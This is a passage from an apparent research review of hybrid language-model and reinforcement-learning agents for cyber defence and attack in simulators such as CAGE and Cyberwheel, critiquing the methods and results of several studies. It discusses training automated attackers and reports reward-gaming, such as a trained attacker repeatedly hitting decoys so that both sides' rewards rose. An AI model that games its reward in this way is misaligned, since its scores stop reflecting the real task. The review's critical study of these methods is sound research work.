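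An agent could instead write the record itself. For programming tasks, *RefactorBench* adds a step that summarises the current state in plain language and appends the summary to the agent's transcript. CTFAgent, a system for security puzzles covered in *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing*, keeps its long-term attack plan in a task tree outside the prompt. Such a record would need less code for each new network, but the model could store an observation it had invented, and every later step would rely on that error. Bogdanov and colleagues didn't test a record written by the model, so it's unclear how many of Llama's 163 points would remain without the designers' code.

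## Using a language model to train a reinforcement learning agent

Some hybrid agents use a language model only while an RL policy trains, whereas others keep a language model planner running while the agent acts. In the first kind, the policy can gain from the model's security knowledge and then defend alone, without waiting for the model's slow replies. The finished policy is fast, but it gives no reasons for its moves.

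The language model may only help PPO reach the same return sooner, or it may raise the final return above what PPO can reach alone. To find out which, researchers have to train the PPO baseline until it stops improving. They also have to check whether they need a language model at all, because most of these methods include security rules that someone wrote by hand, in a prompt or in code.

### Advice on each action

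*Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* uses a language model as a teacher for a PPO agent on a version of CAGE 2. To choose the teacher, the researchers asked four small open models with security training 100 questions each about invented network states and marked the answers by hand. Cyber-Risk-Llama-8B did best, scoring 45.5 out of 100 with the question format that suited it better.

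The model needed a lot of guidance in the prompt. It favoured hosts with "enterprise" in their names over the more important operational server, so the researchers replaced all the names with neutral labels. It then favoured whichever hosts came first, so they listed the hosts in order of priority and stated how many hops each was from the operational server.

During training, the model recommends an action at each step, and the recommendation influences PPO in two ways. An action mask multiplies the probability of every other action by a number c, which starts at 0 and rises to 1. The program then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The second influence is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

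loss = σ × (PPO loss) + (1 − σ) × (−log of the policy's probability for the recommended action) − (a bonus for exploring).

The weight σ also rises from 0 to 1, so PPO gradually takes over from the teacher.

A small calculation shows why the mask isn't enough. Suppose the untrained policy gives the recommended action a probability of 2%. With c = 0, the agent always takes it. When c rises to 0.25, the probability falls to

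0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.25 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%.

With the mask alone, the agent would stop following the advice almost as soon as the mask loosened. The extra loss prevents this by raising the policy's own probability for the recommended action while the mask is still strict. In a preliminary test with a trained RL agent as the teacher, a student trained with the mask but not the extra loss started well, then performed worse than plain PPO once the guidance ended.

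The language model's guidance lasted 64 episodes. In ten runs, guided agents started at an average return of about 55, compared with 25 for plain PPO. An early version learned only the language model's single recommended action and chose it with 99.96% confidence, which made it hard for PPO to improve the policy afterwards. The researchers then trained the agent on the language model's probabilities for every valid action and host, which raised the average return just after the guidance ended from about 59 to 68. The guidance sped up learning, but plain PPO caught up at around episode 4,800 and the final returns were about equal.

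These returns are positive, while the standard CAGE 2 reward cannot exceed 0, so they can't be compared with the competition scores. Konur Tholl's 2025 thesis of the same title describes adding actions such as Patch and Isolate to the environment and normalising the reward.

Using the language model saves training episodes but may not save time. At 32 steps per episode, the length used in the group's later work, 64 episodes require 2,048 replies from the language model. These take about 2.1 hours at 3.69 seconds each if none comes from a cache. They let PPO skip about 144,000 steps in a fast simulator. By comparison, Nyberg and Johnson trained a vector policy for a small CAGE 2 network in about 4 minutes. The researchers also want to avoid the harmful moves that an untrained agent tries. This would matter for training on a live network, but those moves do no harm in a simulator.

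It's also unclear how much of the advice came from the model's knowledge of security, because the prompt ranked the hosts and explained when to use each action. A programmer could turn the same instructions into a rule that picks the suspicious host nearest the operational server, restores it if the intruder is entrenched and otherwise removes the intruder. The study doesn't include a rule like this as a teacher, though the guidance method also worked with a trained RL agent as the teacher.

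### Copying the model into a small policy

If PPO reaches the same result with or without the teacher, researchers could drop the reward and train the agent only to copy the teacher, which is called distillation. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents*, using the same 8-billion-parameter model on a modified CAGE 2. They first added a fixed sequence of reasoning steps to the prompt, which raised the model's own average return by about 35%, to roughly 70.

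At each step of distillation, the language model reads the state and names an action, and a strict mask makes the agent take that action. The student network then adjusts its weights to reduce

−log(probability that the student gives to the model's action).

The loss is 3.9 if the student gives the language model's chosen action a probability of 2%, and 0.1 if it gives that action 90%. The simulator supplies new situations, but the student does not learn from its reward. After 240 episodes, the student acts without the language model. The student has 64,910 parameters, about 0.0008% as many as the language model.

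The distilled agent matched its teacher and beat plain PPO. Tholl and colleagues then trained PPO for 50,000 episodes (1.6 million steps) to see whether it would catch up. After about 23,000 episodes, PPO's average over ten runs sometimes rose above the distilled agent's but never stayed above it. This is the best evidence among these studies that a language model can raise the final score as well as speed up learning.

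The comparison still favours the distilled agent because its weights stop changing after 240 episodes, which keeps its performance level, while PPO keeps updating and its performance fluctuates. Researchers usually deal with this by saving the best version of each PPO run, and some individual runs did beat the distilled agent. The result therefore shows that the distilled agent beats PPO's average at an arbitrary moment, but not that it beats the best policy PPO found. The strength of this PPO baseline is also hard to judge, since the modified reward rules out a comparison with the CAGE 2 entries.

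Tholl and colleagues also tried to improve the distilled policy by training it further with PPO, but its return fell until it matched that of plain PPO. They tested seven remedies, including pretraining the critic, giving it extra training, changing the learning rates and withdrawing the teacher more slowly. Some slowed the fall, but none produced an agent that consistently beat the teacher.

They suggest that the reward may favour a different kind of policy from the teacher's expert behaviour. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because they also used the reward to score the agents. If the teacher's policy earns more reward, a learner that leaves it for a worse one is failing at its own objective. More likely, PPO tends to settle at about the same score wherever it starts. That would fit both studies, since PPO improved on the 2025 teacher, which scored about 55, but did worse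 than the 2026 teacher, which scored about 70.

Distillation doesn't give the student the language model's ability to generalise to a new network. Tholl and colleagues built nine more networks with 4 to 12 hosts and used the same prompt for all of them, but distilled a separate student for each. Plain PPO caught up with the student by about episode 1,250 on the networks with 5, 6, 8 and 9 hosts, and overtook it by about episode 700 on the 7-host network. The distillation procedure transferred to new networks, but the student kept its advantage for long on only some of them.

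For the 13-host network, 240 episodes of 32 steps need 7,680 replies from the language model, which would take nearly 8 hours at 3.69 seconds each. The replies are needed only during training, after which the small policy runs without the language model. The policy also copies the language model's mistakes.

### A reward table written by a language model

A language model can decide what the RL agent gets rewarded for, instead of recommending actions. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Mukherjee, Chatterjee et al., 2025) tests this on a 15-host Cyberwheel network, where the defender can plant a decoy, remove one or do nothing. Experts had already written a reward table in which planting a decoy loses 20 points and doing nothing loses none. The researchers gave this table to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and asked for a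 more proactive defender.

The model's first table gave the defender 20 points for each decoy, plus 2 on every later step, and deducted 5 for doing nothing. After the researchers asked it to keep some penalty for decoys, its second table deducted 5 points for a decoy and 5 for doing nothing. The model also wrote new tables for the actions of an "aggressive" attacker and a "stealthy" attacker. These tables affect the defender's reward, which falls when the attacker succeeds against real hosts.

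Mukherjee and colleagues trained a PPO defender on each of the nine combinations and ran 50 episodes of 100 steps with each. The table gives the number of steps that passed before the attacker's first disruption in 95% of episodes, so higher is better.

| Defender's reward table | Expert's attacker table | "Stealthy" attacker table | "Aggressive" attacker table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's | 15 | 13 | 10 |
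| Model's first | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Model's second | 11 | 18 | 15 |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that a defender should use the expert's reward against an ordinary attacker and switch to the model's second table against a stealthy or aggressive one. The experiment doesn't support this, because the attacker was a fixed script that behaved the same way in all nine cases. The stealthy and aggressive labels changed only the points the defender received in training.

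The table compares nine reward functions against one attacker. Of the eight that the model helped to write, one beat the expert's 15 steps, one equalled it and six did worse, and the eight averaged about 12.9 steps. The winning margin is uncertain because a 95% figure depends on two or three episodes out of 50. The experiment does not measure learning speed, because the training curves show each defender's return under its own reward. Doubling every number in a reward table would double the return without improving the defence.

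The first table also shows a danger of reward design, because a decoy planted at step 10 earns about 200 points by step 100 whether or not it ever stops an attacker. Under the expert's table, the defender loses that many points when the attacker disrupts a server four times. Removing a decoy loses 10 points, so a defender could even earn 10 points each time it planted a decoy and then removed it.

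### When extra reward changes the best policy

Reward shaping means adding points to an environment's reward so that the agent gets more frequent feedback while it learns. Badly chosen points can make a new policy the best one, as in the decoy example. Potential-based reward shaping avoids this by restricting the form of the extra points:

r′ = r + λ [ γ Φ(next) − Φ(now) ].

Here r is the original reward, and the potential Φ is a number that measures how good a situation is. The bracket compares the potential of the next situation with that of the present one. The usual discount factor is γ, and λ sets the size of the effect.

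For a small example, let Φ be 0 when a server is clean and −5 when Red controls it, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.99. When Red takes the server, the shaping term is

0.99 × (−5) − 0 = −4.95.

When Blue restores it on the next step, the term is

0.99 × 0 − (−5) = +5.

A reward one step later counts for 99% as much, so the two terms add up to −4.95 + 0.99 × 5 = 0. The defender loses reward when the server is compromised and gains reward when it recovers, but it can't increase its total by letting Red in and throwing it out again.

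Now replace the potential with a plain bonus of 5 points for every successful Restore. Under the CAGE 2 reward, Blue loses 1 point for the step on which Red holds the server and 1 point for the Restore. The whole cycle is worth

−1 + 0.99 × (−1 + 5) = +2.96.

A defender that keeps Red out altogether gets 0. The bonus has made it better to allow intrusions and clean them up.

The cancellation in the example is general. Over an episode of T steps, each situation's potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from the potentials at the two ends. The total discounted shaping is therefore

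λ [ γᵀ Φ(last) − Φ(first) ].

When the shaping rewards are added up, the potentials of all the situations between the first and the last cancel. The agent's choices don't affect the first situation, so if the researcher sets the potential of the last one to 0, shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total from a given start and doesn't change the ranking of policies. Ng, Harada and Russell published this result in 1999. It also holds when the potential uses only the defender's partial observations, because the potentials cancel along any sequence of observations.

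Potential-based reward shaping keeps the best policy the same, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy sooner, and an unhelpful potential can slow learning. Other forms of shaping may help more, but the researcher has to check that the added rewards are small enough, or well enough aimed, not to distort the goal.

### Bonuses that the model revises during training

*Ask the Expert* keeps the environment's reward and has a language model adjust a small bonus during training. A program uses a breakdown of the defender's penalties to identify which hosts are clean, which are compromised and which of those are newly compromised. It stores the moments when an intrusion spreads.

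After 20 rounds of PPO, and every 10 rounds after that, the program sends up to 20 recent cases to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. It puts the cases with the steepest drops in reward first and includes at most three per host. The prompt also contains the model's earlier suggestions and what happened after them. The model returns a recommended action for particular hosts, such as Remove on Enterprise1.

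The program turns the answer into weights. The recommended action gets 1.0, and Restore, Remove and Analyse get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15 as fallbacks. Whenever a host is newly compromised, PPO's reward for that step becomes

r′ = r + 0.01 × (weight of the action PPO chose).

If the model recommends Remove on Enterprise1 and PPO chooses Restore there, the bonus is 0.005. The advice expires after a set number of rounds. PPO always picks its own actions, so a bad recommendation can mislead it only through the bonus.

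The researchers compared this with plain PPO and with three potential-based versions that use different values of λ. They ran the tests in CAGE 1 and CAGE 2, against both attackers, with episodes of 100 steps. Each figure is a mean return, and the final scores were measured after 300,000 training steps.

| Network and attacker | Early checkpoint | *Ask the Expert*, early | PPO, early | *Ask the Expert*, final | PPO, final | Best potential-based, final |
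|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | 75,000 steps | −59.6 | −80.5 | −22.3 | −25.9 | −34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | 100,000 steps | −27.9 | −36.8 | −9.7 | −27.7 | −18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | 100,000 steps | −61.3 | −89.7 | −17.9 | −21.5 | −24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | 100,000 steps | −98.8 | −139.9 | −28.6 | −30.4 | −34.2 |

The large early lead shrank to less than 4 points by the end of training in three of the four settings. In the fourth, CAGE 1 against Meander, it grew from 9 points to 18. PPO was probably still improving when training ended. Bates and colleagues trained their CAGE 2 agents for 2.5 million steps, more than eight times as long. The final gaps in those three settings may therefore be left over from the early lead.

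The method's CAGE 2 results also look less impressive beside the competition's. Over 100 steps against Meander, the organisers' PPO baseline scored −22.21, better than the method's −28.6. Against B-line, the method scored −17.9, better than the baseline but worse than the winner's −13.76. The comparison is rough because this study averaged over only 20 episodes.

*Ask the Expert* doesn't claim that its bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, and the bonus doesn't have the potential-based form that would guarantee this. But the bonus is too small to do much harm. It adds at most 0.01 per step, or 1 point over an episode, so the best policy for the shaped reward is at most 1 point worse than the best policy for the original. The defender loses 0.1 points per step for an ordinary host under root control, so it would lose more than it gained by letting Red spread just to collect bonuses. These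 limits would change if the training program rescales the rewards before adding the bonus.

The large early gains are hard to explain with such a small bonus. Each round of PPO has at least 2,048 steps, so the language model can't have given advice before step 40,960. In CAGE 1 against B-line, the method was 36 points ahead of PPO at step 50,000, scoring −86.7 to PPO's −122.9. By then, at most four full rounds had used the model's first reply. Before that reply, the agent being trained had received only default bonuses of 0.001 or less. Some of the early lead may come from chance differences between training runs, and the study doesn't state how many runs it averaged.

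The method also has better information in training than the methods it is compared with, because it uses a breakdown of the CAGE penalties. The simulator calculates these penalties from the true state of the network, so the breakdown probably reveals compromised hosts that the observation misses. The potential-based versions used only the observation. *Ask the Expert* treats the breakdown as something a defender could see, but a real network doesn't supply one.

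The method needs at most 13 calls to the language model in a run of 300,000 steps, compared with thousands for methods that call the model at every step. But much of the guidance comes from rules in the program. The fallback weights are fixed, and if the model's reply doesn't mention a newly compromised host, the program gives Restore the full weight of 1.0 for that host. The researchers could have tested the model's contribution by giving Restore full weight on every such host throughout training, with no language model. Without that test, the results can't show whether the model's advice or the fixed rules made the difference.

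### Simple rewards as a control

Bates and colleagues provide some evidence that a simple hand-written reward can work very well. They compared sparse rewards, which give or deduct points in only a few situations, with the detailed formulas that most simulators use. One sparse reward for CAGE 2 gives 1 point for each step on which no host is compromised and Red is still in the user subnet. Another deducts 1 point when Red disrupts the operational server, and a third combines the two.

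They couldn't use return to compare agents trained on different rewards, so they counted compromised hosts. They noticed that the usual count at the end of a step can miss an intrusion. If Red takes a third host and Blue then cleans one in the same step, the simulator shows two compromised hosts, although there were briefly three. Their score uses the higher number.

Bates and colleagues also tested rewards in Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator, on networks of 2 to 50 hosts. The reward that performed best on average gave 1 point when no host was compromised and took away 1 when all were. The version with only the positive point came second, and both beat the usual detailed formula. The worst reward only penalised the loss of the whole network, which suggests that an agent has to receive a sparse reward often enough to learn from it. From the results in Yawning Titan and CAGE 2, they conclude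 that well-chosen sparse rewards train agents more reliably, and that the agents use costly actions sparingly without any penalty for them.

None of the language model studies included such a reward. For Mukherjee and colleagues, it would be a stricter test than the expert's table, because a two-line rule takes less effort to write than a prompt. For *Ask the Expert*, it would show whether PPO needs the model's bonuses or just a better base reward. Counting compromised hosts would also give both studies a common measure that doesn't depend on who wrote the reward.

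## Combining the two while the agent acts, and training language models by reinforcement

A distilled policy retains what it learned from a language model, but it can't query that model about situations that never came up in training. Some researchers therefore keep both the language model and the policy running for the whole episode. Castro and colleagues did this with a mixed defender team, in which a language model worked alongside KEEP agents. The agents below combine the two inside a single attacker or defender, so that the output of one becomes an input to the other.

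### Trained agents as advisers

Yan, Zhang and Huang (2024), in *Depending on yourself when you should*, let RL agents advise a language model that makes the final choice. Their agent, SecurityBot, runs on GPT-3.5 Turbo and plays CAGE 1 as attacker or defender in 100-step episodes. For each side, they trained three advisers, called mentors, using PPO, deep Q-learning and A3C, an older method related to PPO that learns from many copies of the game at once. Each mentor trained for 4,000 episodes against a scripted opponent.

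The language model has other help besides the mentors. It writes a general plan before the game, and a program lists the available actions at each step. Its memory returns the two past steps with the highest product of three scores: how important the model rated the step, how similar the situation was, and how recently it happened. If the agent has repeated an action in the last three steps or gone five steps without a rise in reward, the program treats it as stuck, removes the suspect actions from the list, and gives the model some reasons why they may be failing.

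Whether the model sees a mentor's suggestion depends on a running number called independence. Above 0.6, the model decides alone. At each step the number changes by

[ f(t) − f(t−1) ] + s × min( 0.3 × independence, latest rise in reward − 0.3 ), where f(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.0135 t)).

The function f rises from 0.5 at the start to 0.6 at step 30 and 0.79 at step 100. If independence also starts at 0.5, time alone would end the regular advice at about step 30. The other term adjusts this according to results, with s equal to +1 or −1. Yan and colleagues write that independence should grow when the model earns more reward without a mentor. Their printed formula does the reverse, because it sets s to −1 whenever independence is above the threshold. This may be a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the agent from the paper would have to choose between the two versions.

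A stuck agent can ask for help whatever its independence, and it then gets three suggestions instead of one.

### When the advice helped

Yan and colleagues ran each combination five times and published the rewards as curves. Among the attackers, PPO gained reward quickly because it had learned that the operational hosts are worth most, but its reward levelled off and it kept repeating one action. The language model alone started slowly, spread across more hosts, and earned more per step than PPO from about step 53. The language model with a PPO mentor did better than either alone for the whole episode. Among the defenders, the language model alone performed about as well as PPO at first and better later, and the PPO mentor improved it only slightly.

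The attacker with the PPO mentor saw a suggestion on 61.5% of early steps and followed half of them, so about 31% of its early moves matched the mentor's advice. Later it consulted the mentor on a third of steps, always because it was stuck, and followed 63.6% of the suggestions, or about 21% of its later moves. The sample seems to be only one episode per pairing instead of five, because all twelve published consultation rates correspond to whole numbers of steps out of 52 early and 48 later ones. The model might also have chosen some of the suggested moves without the mentor.

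The attacker did worse with advice from all three mentors than with advice from PPO alone. The program shows the model only the suggestion with the highest confidence, and 75.61% of the suggestions shown came from the deep Q-learning mentor, the weakest adviser. Encouragingly, the model rejected most of the bad advice. It accepted 5.41% of the deep Q-learning mentor's suggestions, compared with 34.61% of PPO's. Deep Q-learning estimates value, not probabilities, and the paper doesn't explain how confidence was made comparable between mentors.

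The defender with three mentors had the best average of all the defenders, but its results varied widely and it accepted fewer than 5% of the suggestions. Suggestions accepted so rarely can't explain much of the gain, which could be due to chance over five runs.

The design should fix two of the model's weaknesses, its lack of knowledge about the particular network and its tendency to repeat itself. The attacker's faster start supports the claim that it fixes the first. The evidence on repetition is weaker, because the check for a stuck agent also runs when the model acts without mentors. The model's late lead over PPO may come from that check, and a programmer could give PPO the same rule as an action mask. Yan and colleagues didn't remove any of the model's four aids to see what each contributed. They also left the mentors' training settings at their defaults, so the PPO agent that the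 combination beat was untuned.

### A language model sets the goals and a trained policy acts

In the reverse arrangement, the language model plans over the long term and an RL executor chooses individual moves. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration, Automation* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tested this arrangement as an attacker on CAGE 4 against H-MARL Expert. PPO trains only the executor, and the language model's weights stay fixed.

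The planner reads a text summary of at most 600 tokens. Every 20 steps, and whenever an action fails, it writes a structured intent containing an action type, a tactic, a target host and a risk level. The executor acts at every step. One small neural network compresses 445 numbers describing the attacker's knowledge into 128, and another turns the intent into 128 more. The policy takes all 256 as input and chooses among ten action types, such as scanning, exploiting, escalating, Impact and Sleep. The program fills in the target from the intent and its own record of the computer network. An action mask rules out any action type that currently has no valid target.

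The division of labour also reduces calls to the language model. A 500-step episode needs at least 25, compared with 500 when a language model picks every action.

Shaikh and colleagues compared this hybrid with 14 language models and the PPO executor, each acting alone. Each attacker played 200 episodes. The table shows in how many episodes the attacker took over at least one host beyond its starting foothold, and how many times in total it tried to exploit, escalate or disrupt.

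| Attacker | Episodes with a compromise | Attack attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and RL | 200 | 3,559 |
| Qwen3-1.7B and RL, with reflection | 199 | 541 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B and RL | 188 | 2,322 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B and RL, with reflection | 182 | 3,765 |
| QwQ-32B alone | 60 | 266 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B alone | 26 | 290 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 13 | 21,746 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 2 | 1,103 |
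| RL alone | 0 | not given |

Used alone, the language models failed in different ways. Foundation-Sec-8B made about 109 attack attempts per episode and almost never succeeded, which looks like the repetition seen in other traces. QwQ-32B made 1.3 attempts per episode and compromised a host in 30% of them, so it was more effective but far more passive. The Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more discovered hosts but never tried to exploit one. An executor that acts at every step and can't choose an impossible action should fix both the unsuccessful attempts and the passivity, and the hybrid's scores are consistent with this.

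### What the hybrid's 100% leaves open

The result for RL alone doesn't seem to be a fair baseline. Without a planner, the PPO executor tried to discover new systems at nearly every step and never took over a host. In *No One Architecture Fits All*, from the same research group, the all-RL attackers gained root against this defender in most episodes, and Foundation-Sec did so without any RL. The score of zero is therefore specific to one training set-up. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the reward for the hybrid and didn't tune it for the RL attacker. They still conclude that neither kind of agent is sufficient alone, but the earlier study is evidence against that.

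The success measure is also easy to satisfy, because it requires only one compromised host, which may be in the contractor's undefended zone, as in the earlier study. Shaikh and colleagues describe the hybrids as reliably reaching escalation and Impact, but their tables don't give rates for either. The attempt counts suggest that the hybrids didn't reach these stages consistently. Taking a host through exploitation, escalation and Impact requires at least three attempts, and the Qwen3 hybrid with reflection averaged 2.7 per episode. It therefore can't have completed the sequence in every episode, yet it was counted as successful in 199 out of 200.

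Reflection is the only component that Shaikh and colleagues switched on and off. With it on, the planner writes a short review after each episode and reads its recent reviews before the next. Reflection didn't improve success rates. Foundation-Sec's change from 188 to 182 successful episodes could be due to chance.

The more important tests are missing. The hybrid differs from the language models alone by its mask and trained executor, and from the RL attacker by its planner and an additional reward. The executor earns 1 point for an action that matches the planner's intent, loses 0.3 for one that doesn't, and earns 5 for taking over a host. If the program applies the matching reward at every step, four matching actions earn about as much as taking over a host, so PPO may mainly be training the executor to follow the planner. That could still produce a good attacker, since the mask makes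 the planner's instructions executable. Testing a language model with the same mask but no trained executor would show how much PPO adds.

Scrambling the planner's intents after training, as *No One Architecture Fits All* did with its RL planner, would be equally useful. If the hybrid scored as well with scrambled intents, the planner would have helped only during training, and the finished attacker could run without it.

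Shaikh and colleagues also conclude that reliable structured output matters more than specialist knowledge, because the smaller general-purpose planner outperformed the larger security-trained one. This is plausible, since other agents have had trouble with formats. But the comparison covers only two planners, and the two training runs used different exploration settings.

### Training a language model by reinforcement

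The security-trained planner blurs the distinction between the two kinds of agent. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained its reasoning version first by supervised fine-tuning, then by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which a program can calculate from the outcome, for example by checking whether an answer is correct. The method isn't limited to reasoning problems. A cyber simulator also calculates outcomes, so a language model can learn in it by trial and error, as a PPO policy does.

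The usual algorithm is a variant of PPO called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In place of PPO's critic, GRPO has the language model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group).

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 1.87, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training makes the last answer more probable and the first two less probable, with the same clipping as PPO. A penalty also keeps the model close to its starting version, which helps preserve what it learned in pretraining.

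Training can't start if every answer in the group earns the same reward, because every advantage is then zero and there is nothing to learn. PPO with a critic has the same problem when every reward is zero. *CyAgent*, a student project by Li at Stanford University, ran into this problem with Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on tasks from Cybench. These tasks are security puzzles in which the model types commands until it finds a hidden answer. The reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise.

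In 3 hours the model made about 80 attempts at the first part of one puzzle, and none succeeded. Li rewrote the prompt to tell the model to answer as soon as it could, then trained it for 8 hours and about 350 attempts, also without success. The model also failed in every attempt at two other puzzles. In many attempts it had already run the commands it needed but ran another one instead of answering. With no success in 350 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, so a longer run might have produced a success to reinforce. These results show how slow such training is when each attempt takes over a minute and only complete success is rewarded.

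*Pentest-R1* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) also trains language models for penetration testing with two-stage RL, because models handle errors poorly and cannot finish long tasks.

### Trident

In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the problem of slow and unrewarded attempts by having the language model write a strategy before the episode instead of choosing actions during it. Another model turns the strategy into a program, which plays the whole episode, and the reward comes at the end. Each episode is therefore a single decision for the language model, a type of problem known as a contextual bandit.

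A summariser model condenses the log of an earlier game, which averages about 111,000 characters on CAGE 4. A planner model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads the summary and writes the strategy. A coder model then writes the program and gets up to three attempts to make it run. GRPO trains only the planner. The program replaces a few decision rules inside the simulator's standard scripted attacker, which still carries out the individual steps, so the program doesn't have to be a complete attacker.

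The design therefore avoids several failures of language model agents. Ordinary code keeps track of hosts, the script issues valid commands, and the model can't lose track partway through an episode because it doesn't act during it. However, the program can handle only the events that the model anticipated when writing it.

The reward counts events in the game's log, with points for each stage of an attack and deductions for failed or invalid actions. A program that doesn't run earns −5. Almost every attempt therefore gets a different score, unlike in Li's puzzles. To check whether this reward reflects harm to the defender, Masukawa and colleagues compared the attacker's reward with the defenders' return on CAGE 4 and found a correlation between −0.87 and −0.94.

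A separate planner was trained against each of five frozen defenders and tested on new random seeds. On CAGE 4, the defenders were a retrained KEEP, two versions of H-MARL and a plain multi-agent PPO team. On a 15-host Cyberwheel network, the defender was a PPO agent that earns reward when the attacker falls for its decoys. The table gives the defender's mean return, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

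| Attacker | KEEP | H-MARL, version 3 | H-MARL, version 4 | Plain PPO team | Cyberwheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard script | −202 | −133 | −941 | −171 | 4,575 |
| PPO attacker | −311 | −272 | −315 | −262 | −66 |
| GPT-4o as planner | −351 | −192 | −845 | −324 | 1,919 |
| Untrained Qwen planner | −499 | −598 | −1,701 | −436 | 2,108 |
| Trained Qwen planner | −2,084 | −850 | −2,242 | −1,717 | 36 |

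Training helped against every defender, even though the comparison favoured the untrained planners. Masukawa and colleagues scored those planners only on programs that ran, but included failures in the trained planner's scores. The results therefore don't show whether training reduced the number of broken programs.

The paper's headline figure is that the attacker degraded CAGE 4 defenders by 628% on average. That is the mean of four percentages, the largest of them for defenders that had lost little to begin with. Adding up the four defenders' losses before and after gives

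(6,892 − 1,447) ÷ 1,447 ≈ 376%.

The share of the damage that came from training also varied. Version 3 of H-MARL lost 465 more points to the untrained planner than to the standard script, and another 252 once the planner was trained. About two thirds of the added loss therefore came from putting a language model into this framework without training it, whereas most of the added loss against KEEP came from training.

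### How strong were the alternatives?

Masukawa and colleagues doubt that too little training explains the PPO attacker's weak results, because they trained it for 4 million steps per defender, more than three times the 1.2 million that Trident used on CAGE 4. But the language model started with pretraining and a working script, while PPO had to learn how to choose actions and hosts from scratch, and its 4 million steps were far fewer than the roughly 250 million for their retrained KEEP. The PPO attacker also had no action mask, and it did much less damage to version 4 of H-MARL than the untrained standard script, which a well-trained attacker should at least match.

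On Cyberwheel, the PPO attacker did slightly better than Trident, reducing the defender's reward to −66, compared with 36 for Trident. The case for the trained language model over plain RL therefore rests on the CAGE 4 results and on a comparison with a PPO attacker that was probably far from its best.

The only larger model in the comparison was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. It did worse than the untrained version of the 7-billion-parameter model, and Masukawa and colleagues suggest this is because they tuned their prompts on the smaller model. The result is weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do in the same role.

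They also conclude that scripted attackers entirely fail to expose these weaknesses, but the audit by Rice and colleagues suggests otherwise. Their hand-edited script reduced H-MARL Expert's score to −842.76, and Trident reduced that of H-MARL version 3 to −849.85. These are probably the same defender, since they score almost equally against the standard attacker, so the script apparently did about as much damage as Trident, a trained language model. Against KEEP, Trident caused nearly twice the loss that the script did, though the two studies used different trained copies of KEEP.

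Each planner was trained and tested against the same defender, and none of the defenders could learn. A trained attacker should find weaknesses in this setup, so the scores estimate how badly a fixed defence policy can do against an attacker trained against it. They don't show how one attacker would do against an unfamiliar defender, or how the defenders would do after training against Trident. Masukawa and colleagues propose joint training of attackers and defenders as future work. They also acknowledge that a new simulator would need new prompts, log parsers and rewards.

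### What the ablations of Trident show

The clearest ablation concerns decoys on Cyberwheel. The simulator's usual reward gives points to the attacker for disrupting a decoy and to the defender for the successful deception. Without a correction, the trained attacker learned to attack decoys repeatedly, and both sides' rewards rose together. Masukawa and colleagues added a deduction for touching a decoy, and the attacker then learned to abandon suspicious hosts. They describe decoy avoidance as something the agent discovered by itself, but it appeared only after the reward penalised touching decoys. The defender's final score of 36 mainly reflects that the decoys stopped working, and doesn't measure how many real servers the attacker disrupted.

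On CAGE 4, they removed two parts of the design in turn and trained each version three times, always against version 3 of H-MARL.

| Version | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | −843 | −856 | −850 | −850 |
| No bonus for efficiency | −885 | −856 | −768 | −836 |
| Coder gets one attempt | −646 | −1,358 | −741 | −915 |

The efficiency bonus made no clear difference to the average. This is unsurprising, because in a 500-step episode the bonus adds 0.004 points per successful event, while each event is worth between 0.05 and 0.3 points.

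Giving the coder a single attempt produced two weaker attackers and one that was far stronger than any run of the full design. Masukawa and colleagues call the strong run an outlier and keep the repair attempts to make training stable. That is sensible for a method others have to reproduce, but someone testing a defender wants to know the worst loss any attacker can cause. For this defender, the worst loss in the study came from the single-attempt version.

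## Recent language models on emulated networks and real machines

Researchers have compared language models with RL agents almost entirely in simulators. When Red exploits a server in CAGE 4, the program only draws a random number and updates its record. An emulated range runs real operating systems and services, usually on virtual machines, which the experimenters set up with known weaknesses and try to seal off from the internet. An attacker there must write commands that work on the actual software, as the attackers in Mamun and colleagues' study had to. People depend on a live network for their work. Its owners don't have a full list of its weaknesses and can't reset it after each attempt.

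### Why RL agents rarely leave the simulator

An RL agent learns by playing, and real machines are slow to play on. Bates and colleagues gave each CAGE 2 defender 2.5 million training steps. If one action on a real machine took ten seconds, a training run of that length would take

2,500,000 × 10 s = 25,000,000 s ≈ 289 days.

Running many copies of the cyber range in parallel would shorten training, but each copy needs its own machines. A researcher can test a language model without training it on the task and get a rough score from ten attempts.

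The action menu is another obstacle. A CAGE 2 policy chooses among 145 predefined commands, whereas an attacker on a real machine can type anything. Someone has to write a program that turns each menu entry into working commands and the machine's output back into numbers. The developers of NASimEmu did this for attackers by pairing their simulator with an emulator that accepts the same actions. CybORG's developers stopped work on their emulator. Language models already read and write the kind of text that real machines use.

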